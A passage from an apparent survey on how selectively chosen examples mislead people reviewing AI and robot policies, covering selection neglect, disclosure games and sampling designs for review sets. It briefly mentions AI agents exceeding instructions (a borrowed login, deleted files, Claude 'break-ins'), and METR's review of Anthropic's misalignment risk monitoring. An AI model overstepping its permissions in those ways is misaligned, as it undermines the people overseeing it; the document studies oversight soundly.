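Both measures depend on how the testers chose the runs. If they had run twice as many tests on wet floors, the group would contain 80 failures and 40 successes. The error ratio would still be 2.0, but coverage would rise to 80 of 140 failures, or 57%. If a search had instead added 40 failures and no successes, the error ratio would double to 4.0, even though the robot would be no more likely to slip.

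Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong in at least a third of cases. They acknowledge that the right cutoff depends on the use. A model that fails in 1 of 100 cases overall may have no group that meets this cutoff, but a group where it fails in 1 of 20 is still five times as risky as average. Reviewers would need to learn to check the model's answers in that group, because rejecting them all would discard 19 good answers for every bad one.

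The reviewer therefore needs both the rate and the description. The materials for *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) include both for each task. For stacking cups, they give a success rate of 4 in 10 and describe a failure in which the robot picked up the cup and dropped it in the sink.

### Early attempts at teaching

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), the first of two studies led by Hussein Mozannar, taught people when to let an AI answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. The AI was simulated, and it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers assumed that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, whereas much of the research on machine teaching models the learner as inferring a reward. Each of nine lessons began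 with a question. The learner then saw two contrasting cases, one just inside the region the lesson covered and one just outside it, and wrote their own rule.

Of the 50 people who took these lessons, 25 wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at music questions. Only 14 of 50 did when the examples were chosen by an older method and came without contrasting cases. People who wrote accurate rules scored about 9 points higher on the final test than the rest, but more careful people may have done better at both tasks.

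Overall, the lessons made almost no difference to test scores, which averaged 58.2 with the lessons and 57.6 without. The score, out of 100, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. People who took the lessons scored 10 points higher on questions they answered themselves but 7 points lower on those they left to the AI. The untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Still, even people with accurate rules often let the AI answer when it was wrong.

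The 2023 study used real AI systems and the automatic process described above. Each group had 50 people, and everyone who worked with the AI first received general information about its accuracy. During the test, some also saw a recommendation on whether to use the AI's answer.

| Condition | Traffic lights, correct | Exam questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
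| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), but it is less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practiced with feedback on examples chosen by Domino, without seeing descriptions. They got 80.4% right, which was not significantly better than people without lessons, but the 2.2-point gap between them and the fully taught group could also easily be due to chance.

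On the exam questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) suggest this was because the AI was much better than the people and because its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which already warned people. The lower score with recommendations alone could be due to chance (p = 0.101 after correction).

### Why the exam lessons seemed to fail

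Stringham and colleagues investigated three possible explanations for the result on exam questions: the model's errors had no teachable pattern, the program did not find the patterns, or the final test measured the wrong thing.

They ruled out the first by sorting questions by labels that people had already given them, such as the school subject. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects of the exam and in two health subjects. On a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five groups met the cutoff for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still be unprepared for the rest. If this trend continues, such broad patterns will be less useful for current models.

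The second explanation has some support. The researchers tested four automatic methods on these known patterns and scored how well the best description matched each one, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method averaged 3.25 at best. Its description for abstract algebra, for example, referred vaguely to complex mathematical problem-solving. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, averaging 2.9 to 4.5. But the scores measured only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method could add false ones without losing points.

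The third explanation is that people learn the lesson but can't use it. Someone might realize that the AI will probably get a virology question wrong and still not know the answer, so their accuracy on the exam would not improve. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain.

Twenty people answered this for 20 exam questions, studied the descriptions from the 2023 study, then answered it again for the same questions in a new random order. Eighteen of them improved (p = 0.0009). The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and those with it gained 11.

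This is encouraging, but the study had no control group that answered twice without lessons, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because only two of six online workers in a pilot study had given answers the researchers trusted. The model, GPT-3.5, was already old.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain. Each set included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognize this. Accuracy on them rose from 0 to 63%, but nobody could have known before the lesson which questions these were. If those five counted towards the total, they would have added about 16 points, roughly the whole average gain.

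### When people apply a pattern too widely

The results for individual subjects also reveal harm.

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

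With one exception, people improved only on subjects that the descriptions mentioned. The descriptions did not mention the subjects where accuracy fell, and people seem to have applied a similar-sounding description instead. One description covered sociology, where the AI usually succeeded. People apparently extended it to moral scenarios, where the AI usually failed, and their predictions of failure dropped from 16 to 3. People had also learned that the AI was bad at mathematical calculation, which seems to have made them stop trusting it on machine learning and statistics questions it could answer.

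So a reviewer may be worse off after a lesson in exactly the cases that lie near its edge. The researchers had included the five questions that matched no description to check whether people applied the lessons too widely, and after the lesson people still got more than a third of them wrong. A lesson on sociology could include a moral scenario as an example from just outside the group, and a test could ask whether the description applies before asking whether the AI will succeed. A wrong answer would then reveal whether the person had misremembered the pattern or misapplied it. (The section on assembling a review set covers other ways of testing reviewers.)

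### Learning a pattern through practice

Reviewers may not need descriptions of failures they can see. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people worked through 16 French recordings with machine translations into English. For each sentence, they could accept the translation or give up points for a professional one. A program then used the English text to answer a question. People earned points if the answer was correct and lost points if it was wrong because of a translation error they had missed.

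People who spoke French fluently or fairly well scored higher with practice. Those with only basic French did not learn where the system failed and began paying for more translations to be safe. People noticed incomplete or unnatural sentences most easily. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic, although the system was worse at sports than at science. A pattern like that is a good one to describe to reviewers, because they can't see it in any single sentence.

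Giving some participants a transcript of the French recording helped them learn where the system went wrong. Highlighting the errors in the translation raised accuracy, but people came to rely on the highlights and learned less about the system. The comparison is tentative because each group had only 15 people. The highlights were also better than a real reviewer could expect, because the program that made them had access to a correct English version. Reviewers who read only the passages that a judge model has marked could also come to rely on the marks and learn less about the policy, and they would be no better prepared for the failures the judge misses.

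## How selected examples mislead

Genuine clips can still lead a reviewer to the wrong verdict, because their value as evidence depends on how someone chose them. Suppose a cleaning robot runs either policy A, which fails in one of every 10,000 episodes, or policy B, which fails in one of every 100. A reviewer who considers the two equally likely watches five episodes, and the robot fails in all five.

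If the five clips are a random sample, their probability is (1/100)^5 under policy B and (1/10,000)^5 under policy A. The ratio is 100^5, so the clips are 10 billion times as likely under B as under A.

Now suppose a program searched 100,000 recordings and picked out five failures. Under policy B there would be about 1,000 failures to choose from, so the program would certainly find five. Under policy A there would be about ten, and the chance of at least five is 97%. Finding five is therefore only 1/0.97, or about 1.03, times as likely under B as under A. The clips show the reviewer what a failure looks like but barely help to tell the two policies apart.

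The number of recordings matters as much as the search itself:

| Recordings from which someone picked five failures | Chance that A supplies five | Chance that B supplies five | Odds in favor of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no selection) | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^10 | 10 billion to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 13 million | 97% | 13 million to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | Almost 100% | 270 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 97% | Almost 100% | 1.03 to 1 |

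A reviewer who knows only that someone looked for failures can't tell which row applies, so they can't tell whether the clips are overwhelming evidence or hardly any evidence at all.

Picked successes mislead in the same way. Suppose the alternative to A is policy C, which fails in 99 of every 100 episodes. Five random episodes without a failure would favor A over C by about 10 billion to one. But in 100,000 recordings, even policy C would succeed about 1,000 times. Anyone who wanted five clean clips of it could find them, and those clips would not favor either policy. (Between A and B, five clean episodes hardly help even if they are random. They favor A by 1.05 to one, because B also gets through five episodes without a failure 95% of the time.)

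### What people assume about the person choosing

Reviewers often don't know the selection rule, so they have to assume one. That assumption can change their conclusion, even with only two clips. Suppose a building manager sees one clip of the robot climbing a 1° ramp and another of it climbing a 12° ramp, and wants to know whether the steepest ramp it can climb is 12° or 24°.

| How someone chose the ramps | Odds in favor of a 12° limit |
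|---|---|
| Without regard to what the robot can climb | 1 to 1 |
| At random from the whole-degree ramps it can climb | 4 to 1 |
| To teach the manager, by showing the gentlest and the steepest it can climb | The limit must be 12° |

If the ramps were chosen without regard to the robot's ability, which cognitive scientists call weak sampling, the clips don't favor either limit, because a robot with either one would have climbed both ramps. If they were chosen at random from the ramps the robot can climb (strong sampling), each ramp had a probability of 1/12 under the lower limit and 1/24 under the higher one, so the two clips together favor the lower limit by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4. If a teacher chose them (pedagogical sampling), the lack of a 24° ramp suggests the lower limit, because a teacher would have shown one if the robot could climb it.

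Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modeled teaching mathematically in *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning*. The teacher favors examples that will make the learner believe the right answer, and the learner interprets the examples with this in mind. Each side's reasoning depends on the other's, so the model solves for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other. In one of their experiments, learners had to work out the position of a hidden rectangle from points inside it. Teachers tended to mark opposite corners. Learners who knew a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles around them than learners who knew no teacher was involved.

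This makes sense when a helpful teacher chooses the examples, but it can be dangerous with other selection methods. A manager who sees no clips of stairs might assume that an expert left them out because the robot handles stairs well. But HIGHLIGHTS could leave stairs out because the robot never learned that they are dangerous and so gave them a low score.

People can adjust their conclusions to a different selection rule when someone explains it. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Sampling and Inductive Inference*, showed people identical sets of animals that all shared a newly discovered property. Some participants learned that only one category of animal, such as birds, had been sampled. Others learned that the animals had been picked because they had the property. The absence of mammals is uninformative if nobody sampled mammals, but it suggests that mammals lack the property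 if any animal with it could have appeared. In all four experiments, people who thought the animals had been picked for the property were less inclined to think other kinds of animal had it.

The same reasoning applies to ten clips of the robot slipping on wet floors. Viewers learn nothing about carpets from these clips if the tester looked only at wet floors. But if the tester collected slips from the whole building, the clips are some evidence that carpets are safer, or at least that the robot spends little time on them.

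### Knowing the rule without using it

Participants in these studies had only to adjust in the right direction, but estimating a failure rate also requires adjusting by the right amount. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people adjust correctly when they know exactly how the selection works. At a University of Bonn laboratory, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants estimated the average of the six.

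Each person first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, favoring those that matched the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed all the remaining numbers above 100 and added numbers below 100 only if needed to reach a minimum of three.

In one task, a person who followed the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, because the computer would otherwise have shown them, and the possible numbers below 100 average 70. The best estimate of the average of all six numbers was therefore (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. The 74 people with missing numbers estimated 119.4 on average. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, estimated 109.8 on average.

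Enke measured this error, called selection neglect, across eight tasks on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. People with missing numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their expected profit was €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

These averages combine two different kinds of participant. About half of them followed a consistent method, and 87% of that half either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Two reviewers who watch the same clips could therefore disagree about a policy because only one of them considered the clips that were left out.

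Everyone in the experiment knew the selection rule. Participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start, including one about which numbers the computer would always show. Another 75 people completed six extra tasks and learned the true averages as they went, but there was no sign that this feedback made them neglect the missing numbers any less.

Enke tested whether people neglect the missing numbers because correcting for them is too difficult or because the numbers don't occur to them. One version of the experiment showed an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers that were not visible. The reminder didn't make the arithmetic any easier, but it reduced neglect by about half.

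Two other versions made it equally easy to correct for the missing numbers and differed only in the visible ones. After a first guess of "above", every missing number was a 70. Some people saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the simpler numbers. The harder calculation seems to have made people less likely to think about what was missing. Reviewing a long transcript takes much more attention than averaging four numbers, so selection neglect could be worse there, although the experiment did not test anything like that.

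Many people neglected the missing numbers even when the computer chose the visible ones at random. In a version with eight numbers, participants saw four. The other four were equally likely to be high or low, so the best guess for each was 100, but many people again averaged only what they saw. A reviewer with strong evidence that a policy's failure rate is low could make the same mistake after seeing one failure in a random sample of five episodes. The sample's failure rate is 20%, but five episodes should not outweigh the earlier evidence.

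Other people's good judgment can also skew which examples are available. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Better investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the outcomes others can observe are better than those of a typical project. A policy's records could be skewed in a similar way if experienced operators take over whenever the robot approaches a difficult staircase. The remaining recordings would show few falls, and the more skilled the operators were, the safer the robot would seem without them.

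So telling reviewers the selection rule helps, but it does not reliably repair their judgment. Hayes and colleagues' participants used the rule when it determined which conclusion made sense. Many of Enke's participants understood the rule and still ignored it when they made a numerical estimate. The Bonn participants also had an advantage over most reviewers, because they could work out how many numbers were missing and what they were on average. Someone who learns only that ten clips are "the worst we found" would have to guess both. (The next section covers ways of giving reviewers this information.)

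Selection neglect may also partly explain why viewers in Frost and colleagues' study did worse than guessing after watching an agent only in familiar rooms. A reviewer misled in this way may still feel confident, since people's confidence often didn't match their accuracy in the studies of critical states.

### When the chooser wants a particular verdict

A company that wants approval for its robot has a reason to show its best results and withhold the rest. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom argued that withholding results can fail completely, because a skeptical buyer will assume the worst.

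Suppose five companies have each tested a robot in 100 episodes, with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 failures respectively. A buyer knows these five results but not which company got which. Each company must either publish its true result or say nothing.

1. If every company said nothing, the buyer would expect 20 failures from each. The companies with 0 and 10 would do better by publishing.
2. The buyer would then expect an average of 30 failures from the three silent companies, so the company with 20 would publish.
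3. The average for the last two would be 35, so the company with 30 would publish too.

Only the company with 40 failures is left, and its silence reveals its result. Economists call this process unraveling.

Unraveling depends on several conditions, and AI companies' disclosures often fail to meet them. The buyer must be able to trust a published result, know which results the company would like to publish, and know that the company has a result to hide. Suppose the five results are equally common across a large market, but half of the companies never ran the test, and their robots would have averaged 20 failures. If the companies with 30 and 40 failures say nothing, the buyer expects only about 24 failures from a silent company. A company with 40 failures then benefits from being mistaken for one that never tested its robot.

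Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company is hiding something or doesn't know about it. For example, when Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins on July 30, 2026, it left out a fourth incident because its first search had missed it. Someone who learned of that incident later could have mistaken the omission for concealment.

A company's silence about its test results is weaker evidence that they are bad if the company has another good reason to keep them secret, such as preventing competitors from copying its methods. A company with good results may then stay silent too.

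Finally, the buyer has to draw the skeptical conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, and then a receiver guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If unraveling had been complete, only senders with a 1 would have had any reason to stay silent, and receivers would have responded to silence by guessing 1.

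In practice, senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender reported nothing. Senders withheld numbers because they expected receivers to guess too high. They predicted the guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses when they reported nothing withheld more.

Receivers were not skeptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Feedback had not helped in Enke's study, but the disclosure game was simpler, because a receiver only had to learn that silence usually meant a low number. Reviewers of AI policies may rarely get the chance to learn this, since they seldom find out what a company left out. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

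### When selected results are more informative

A company can run many episodes and show only the best ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random results, and finds that the selected results can be more informative, depending on how luck varies between runs.

Suppose each run's score equals the robot's true ability plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. The reviewer sees only the company's best run but knows how many runs there were. The reviewer can estimate the robot's ability by taking the best run's score and subtracting the luck that the best of that many runs has on average. The table shows this correction for two kinds of luck. One follows a bell curve, and the other follows an exponential distribution, in which an occasional run is much luckier than the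 rest.

| Runs by the company | Bell curve: points to subtract | Bell curve: typical error left | Exponential: points to subtract | Exponential: typical error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 4.3 | 41.9 | 12.8 |

If luck follows a bell curve, the best of 100 runs is a much better guide to the robot's ability than one random run. Extreme luck is so rare that the best run gets about the same amount of luck each time, and the reviewer can subtract it. If luck follows an exponential distribution, the best run may have been extraordinarily lucky, so its score is a poorer guide than a random run's.

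This benefit depends on the reviewer knowing how many runs the company made. If luck follows a bell curve, a reviewer who sees the best of 100 runs but thinks it is the best of ten overrates the robot by 25.1 − 15.4 = 9.7 points. A reviewer who thinks it is a random run overrates the robot by 25.1 points. A company that can make extra runs in secret therefore has a strong incentive to do so.

If clips show only whether a run succeeded or failed, five selected successes are weak evidence, because almost any policy can produce them. Such clips become informative only when the company has to show a large share of its runs. If a reviewer asks for the 95 best of 100 recorded runs and all 95 succeed, at most five of the 100 failed. If one of the 95 fails, at least six of the 100 failed, because the company would have shown another success if it had one.

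### A theme that disappeared in other texts

Selected examples can also mislead researchers who have no stake in the answer. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described such a case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older Google language model that represents text as long lists of numbers. To learn what one of these numbers represents, researchers often rank sentences by it and read the highest-ranked ones. If those are all about music, for example, they may conclude that the number measures how much a sentence is about music.

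The researchers ranked sentences from several collections of text in this way. The top sentences from one collection could suggest a clear meaning, while those from another suggested a different one or had no obvious theme. The numbers represented something more complicated than any single set of top sentences implied.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. BERT also contributes to it by giving similar sentences similar numbers, which places them close together. The highest-ranked sentences from one collection can therefore resemble each other just because they come from the same small region.

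A building manager could make the same mistake by looking only at the ten runs in which the robot used the most power. In an office, those runs might all be on thick carpet, so the manager would conclude that carpet is what strains the motor. In a hospital with no carpet, they might all be on ramps, so the manager would conclude that it is ramps. Each conclusion would fit the top ten runs in that building but leave out whatever else makes the motor work hard.

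A reviewer who reads only the ten transcripts that a judge model scored highest for exceeding instructions runs a similar risk. If all ten involve a borrowed login, the reviewer may decide that the agent has a problem with logins, but a different set of tasks might have put deleted files at the top. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Reading the next ten transcripts from the same tasks would be a weaker test, because the choice of tasks could easily give them the same theme.

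### Examples missing from a public report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raised this rating one step from the previous report's "very low".

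Even a report of that length can give readers a selected set of examples. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version of the report. They concluded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader of the public version would have thought better of the monitoring because those examples were missing.

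Their best guess was still that Anthropic's rating was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers also relied on selected evidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". The report gave them more examples than the public had, but Anthropic had chosen those examples. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

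A later assessment gave readers more information about what was missing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

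This removes one obstacle to Milgrom's argument, because readers know that the company has the evidence and chose not to publish it. They still can't assume it is unfavorable. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers, which could apply to favorable and unfavorable evidence alike. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

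## Assembling a review set and testing the reviewers

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 episodes of its cleaning robot and must decide whether to deploy it. A monitor, a program that detects crash sounds and sudden stops, has flagged 200 of the episodes. The reviewers have time to watch 150 episodes. Separate lines of research support the steps below, but nobody seems to have tested the steps together.

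1. Write down the verdict and the mistake that would cost most.
2. Fix the selection rule before anyone looks at an episode.
3. Combine a random part with a targeted part.
4. Label each example with the rule that selected it.
5. Collect the reviewers' verdicts separately.
6. Check the verdicts against episodes that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Deciding before anyone looks

The company should first write down which verdict it needs, because each verdict calls for different examples. It should then divide the review time according to which mistake would be worst. If the worst mistake is deploying a robot that falls down stairs, reviewers should spend most of their time on failures found by deliberate search. If it is rejecting a good robot because of one freak accident, they need to see more ordinary episodes. When a company skips this step, reviewers judge the robot by different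 standards. Two reviewers can both be right about the episodes, yet one rejects the robot because a fall looked terrible and the other approves it because falls are rare.

Fixing the selection rule early prevents people from choosing among several sets. If the robot fails in 5% of episodes, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no failures. Someone who can draw five samples and keep the best one has an 89% chance of getting a set with no failures. Similar selection can happen without dishonesty. *Transect* warns that analysts who study transcripts with language models choose the judge, its instructions and the unit it judges, and that a series of defensible choices can add up to a result nobody can reproduce. Its software has users define the labels in advance and stores the settings behind each judgment.

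The written rule should specify the collection of episodes, the version of the monitor, the number of episodes from each group, and the random seed. A colleague who follows it should get the same set. If they get a different one, someone made some of the choices after the rule was written.

The rule should also cover when to stop. Reviewers who keep watching until the failure rate looks acceptable will often stop at a lucky moment, and an ordinary 95% interval does not account for this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that stay valid as checking continues. In a test of estimating the share of news headlines that were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, compared with 742 for the next best method. About 55% of those headlines were misinformation,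 so the reduction in labels may not hold for failures as rare as the robot's.

### Estimating the failure rate from a mixed set

The reviewers watch 50 of the 200 flagged episodes, chosen at random, and find that 20 are bad. They also watch 100 random episodes from the other 9,800 and find one bad. Each flagged episode they watched stands for four (200/50), and each unflagged one stands for 98 (9,800/100), so the estimated number of bad episodes is

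(20 × 4) + (1 × 98) = 178

or 1.8% of the 10,000. Someone who pools the 150 episodes gets 21/150, or 14%, which is eight times too high. This mistake is easy to expose. If the reviewers watched another 100 flagged episodes and found 40 more bad ones, the pooled rate would jump to 24%, although the robot had not changed. The weighted estimate would stay at 178.

More than half of the estimate comes from one episode. The total would have been 80 if the reviewers had judged that episode good, and 276 if they had found a second one like it. The 95% interval is about 2 to 530 bad episodes for the unflagged group, but only about 50 to 110 for the flagged group. Any extra time is therefore better spent on unflagged episodes.

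The random part covers bad episodes that the monitor missed. The targeted part shows reviewers more of the ways the robot fails than a purely random set of 150 episodes would, because that set would contain only about three bad ones.

Pinterest uses a similar design every day to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A higher risk score raises an item's chance of entering the sample. A language model, not the score, determines whether the item breaks a rule, and the company checks the model against human experts. Every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate weights items to correct for their unequal chances, as importance sampling does in simulators.

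Dobi and colleagues also show why false alarms matter so much when failures are rare. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the labeler mistakes 0.1% of the harmless ones for violations, about half of its detections are false. Likewise, if the robot's reviewers mistake 1% of good episodes for bad ones, they will find about one "bad" episode among 100 unflagged ones even if all 100 are good. A second reviewer should therefore check the one unflagged episode judged bad before anyone relies on the figure of 178. When Pinterest's system sends an alert about a sudden change, the company sends experts the detections that most influence the estimate.

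### Splitting a fixed budget

Statisticians have had a formula for dividing a sample between groups since 1934. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) restates for testing AI models, gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to

size of the group × standard deviation within the group

For outcomes that are either good or bad, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad ones. The flagged group has a weight of 200 × 0.49 = 98 and the unflagged group has a weight of 9,800 × 0.0995 = 975, so about 14 of the 150 viewings should go to flagged episodes. The table compares this split with others, assuming there are truly 80 bad episodes in the flagged group and 98 in the unflagged group.

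| Split of 150 viewings | Typical error in the estimated total | Bad episodes the reviewers can expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 107 | 3 |
| 3 flagged, 147 unflagged (proportional to size) | 98 | 3 |
| 14 flagged, 136 unflagged (Neyman) | 87 | 7 |
| 50 flagged, 100 unflagged | 98 | 21 |
| 150 flagged | No estimate of the total | 60 |

The monitor improves the estimate only slightly, but it can multiply the number of failures the reviewers see. Here the company's split of 50 and 100 is as precise as the proportional split and shows seven times as many failures. Another 100 viewings would reduce the typical error from 98 to 69 if they all went to unflagged episodes, but only to 97 if they all went to flagged ones.

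Neyman's formula requires standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. If the reviewers found no bad episodes among the first 100 unflagged ones, the estimated standard deviation for that group would be zero, and under the formula the reviewers would get no more unflagged episodes, even though up to 3% could still be bad. *TS-Neyman* avoids this by continuing to sample groups whose spread is uncertain.

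The formula can also misallocate labels when it relies on a monitor's own confidence. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested allocation rules on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each answer, so the researchers could reveal 250 of the 1,000 judgments per system and compare each estimate with the result from the full set. They sorted the answers into ten groups by an automatic score. Giving more labels to the groups where the scores implied more uncertainty halved the squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. For the second system, the scores in the top group were close to 1, which implied that the evidence supported nearly every answer, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five. The evidence actually supported only 77% of the group's answers.

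Liu and colleagues recommend starting more simply, by giving each group labels in proportion to its size and weighting the groups by size in the estimate. In eight comparisons based on human preferences, sampling without the score groups produced 7% to 62% more squared error. With the groups, the best possible linear correction based on the scores reduced the error by only 1% to 5%.

People should avoid giving every group the same number of labels by default. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on exam questions by grouping its answers according to the confidence it had stated. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number and 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to group size. The best possible split would have given 2.41. Many of the models in the study were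 overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the confidence only sorts answers into groups and people still check a random sample from each. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents software for such designs, likewise notes that using a poor score to steer sampling wastes labels but doesn't make the result invalid.

A company without a monitor can form groups in other ways. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) runs a smaller model ten times on each question and groups the questions by how much its answers differ in meaning.

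Choi and colleagues found that letting a judge model do most of the labeling, and using people only to measure its errors, would rarely save human work. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample, and on a second benchmark, with images, none did. A judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right, but it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

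The budget question changes if the verdict is a ranking. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) looked for the texts that best reveal which translation systems are better. To rank the systems as well as randomly chosen texts did, they needed 71% as many texts when they chose ones on which automatic scores ranked the systems in the usual order, 77% when they chose ones that the systems translated very differently, and 85% when they chose the hardest ones. They advise against choosing the hardest texts. Hard texts take people longer to judge, and if one system's poor results helped decide which texts counted as hard, the test is unfair to that system.

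### Choosing typical and atypical cases together

The random part of a set represents the collection on average, but a small sample can easily contain several versions of the same episode. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, choose typical cases, called prototypes, then add criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent poorly.

Their method needs a measure of how similar two cases are. It picks prototypes that are similar to many cases in the collection and different from each other. It then scores every remaining case:

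average similarity to the whole collection − average similarity to the prototypes

A case with a score far above zero is of a kind the prototypes underrepresent, and one with a score far below zero is of a kind they overrepresent. The criticisms are the cases with scores furthest from zero, with a bonus for differing from each other.

In a simplified example, 68% of the robot's episodes take place on open floor, 28% on carpet and 4% beside the stairwell. Episodes of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and episodes of different kinds have a similarity of 0. The best ten prototypes are seven from open floor and three from carpet. Open-floor episodes then score 0.68 − 0.70 = −0.02, carpet episodes score 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02, and stairwell episodes score 0.04 − 0 = 0.04, so the first criticism is a stairwell episode.

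Criticisms can't replace a search for failures. If the robot got stuck in an elevator once in 1,000 episodes, that episode would score only 0.001, so the method would not select it. The method also doesn't measure whether an episode went well. Its results depend on the similarity measure, and a measure that compared only the robot's speed would not distinguish carpet from stairs.

The evidence that criticisms help people is limited. In a pilot study, four participants assigned photographs of animals to one of six groups, such as kinds of fox, after seeing examples of each group. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random photographs and 56% with all the photographs. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, lists the small number of participants among the paper's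 open questions.

Vamshi and Yang apply prototypes to policies in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They train a small network to place situations close together if the policy takes the same action in them, then pick one real recorded situation for each action, so an expert doesn't have to choose the prototypes by hand. But if a car brakes at red lights and also brakes for no reason on bridges, the single example of braking might show a red light. A reviewer would need criticisms or more prototypes to learn about the bridges.

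### Labeling the examples and collecting verdicts

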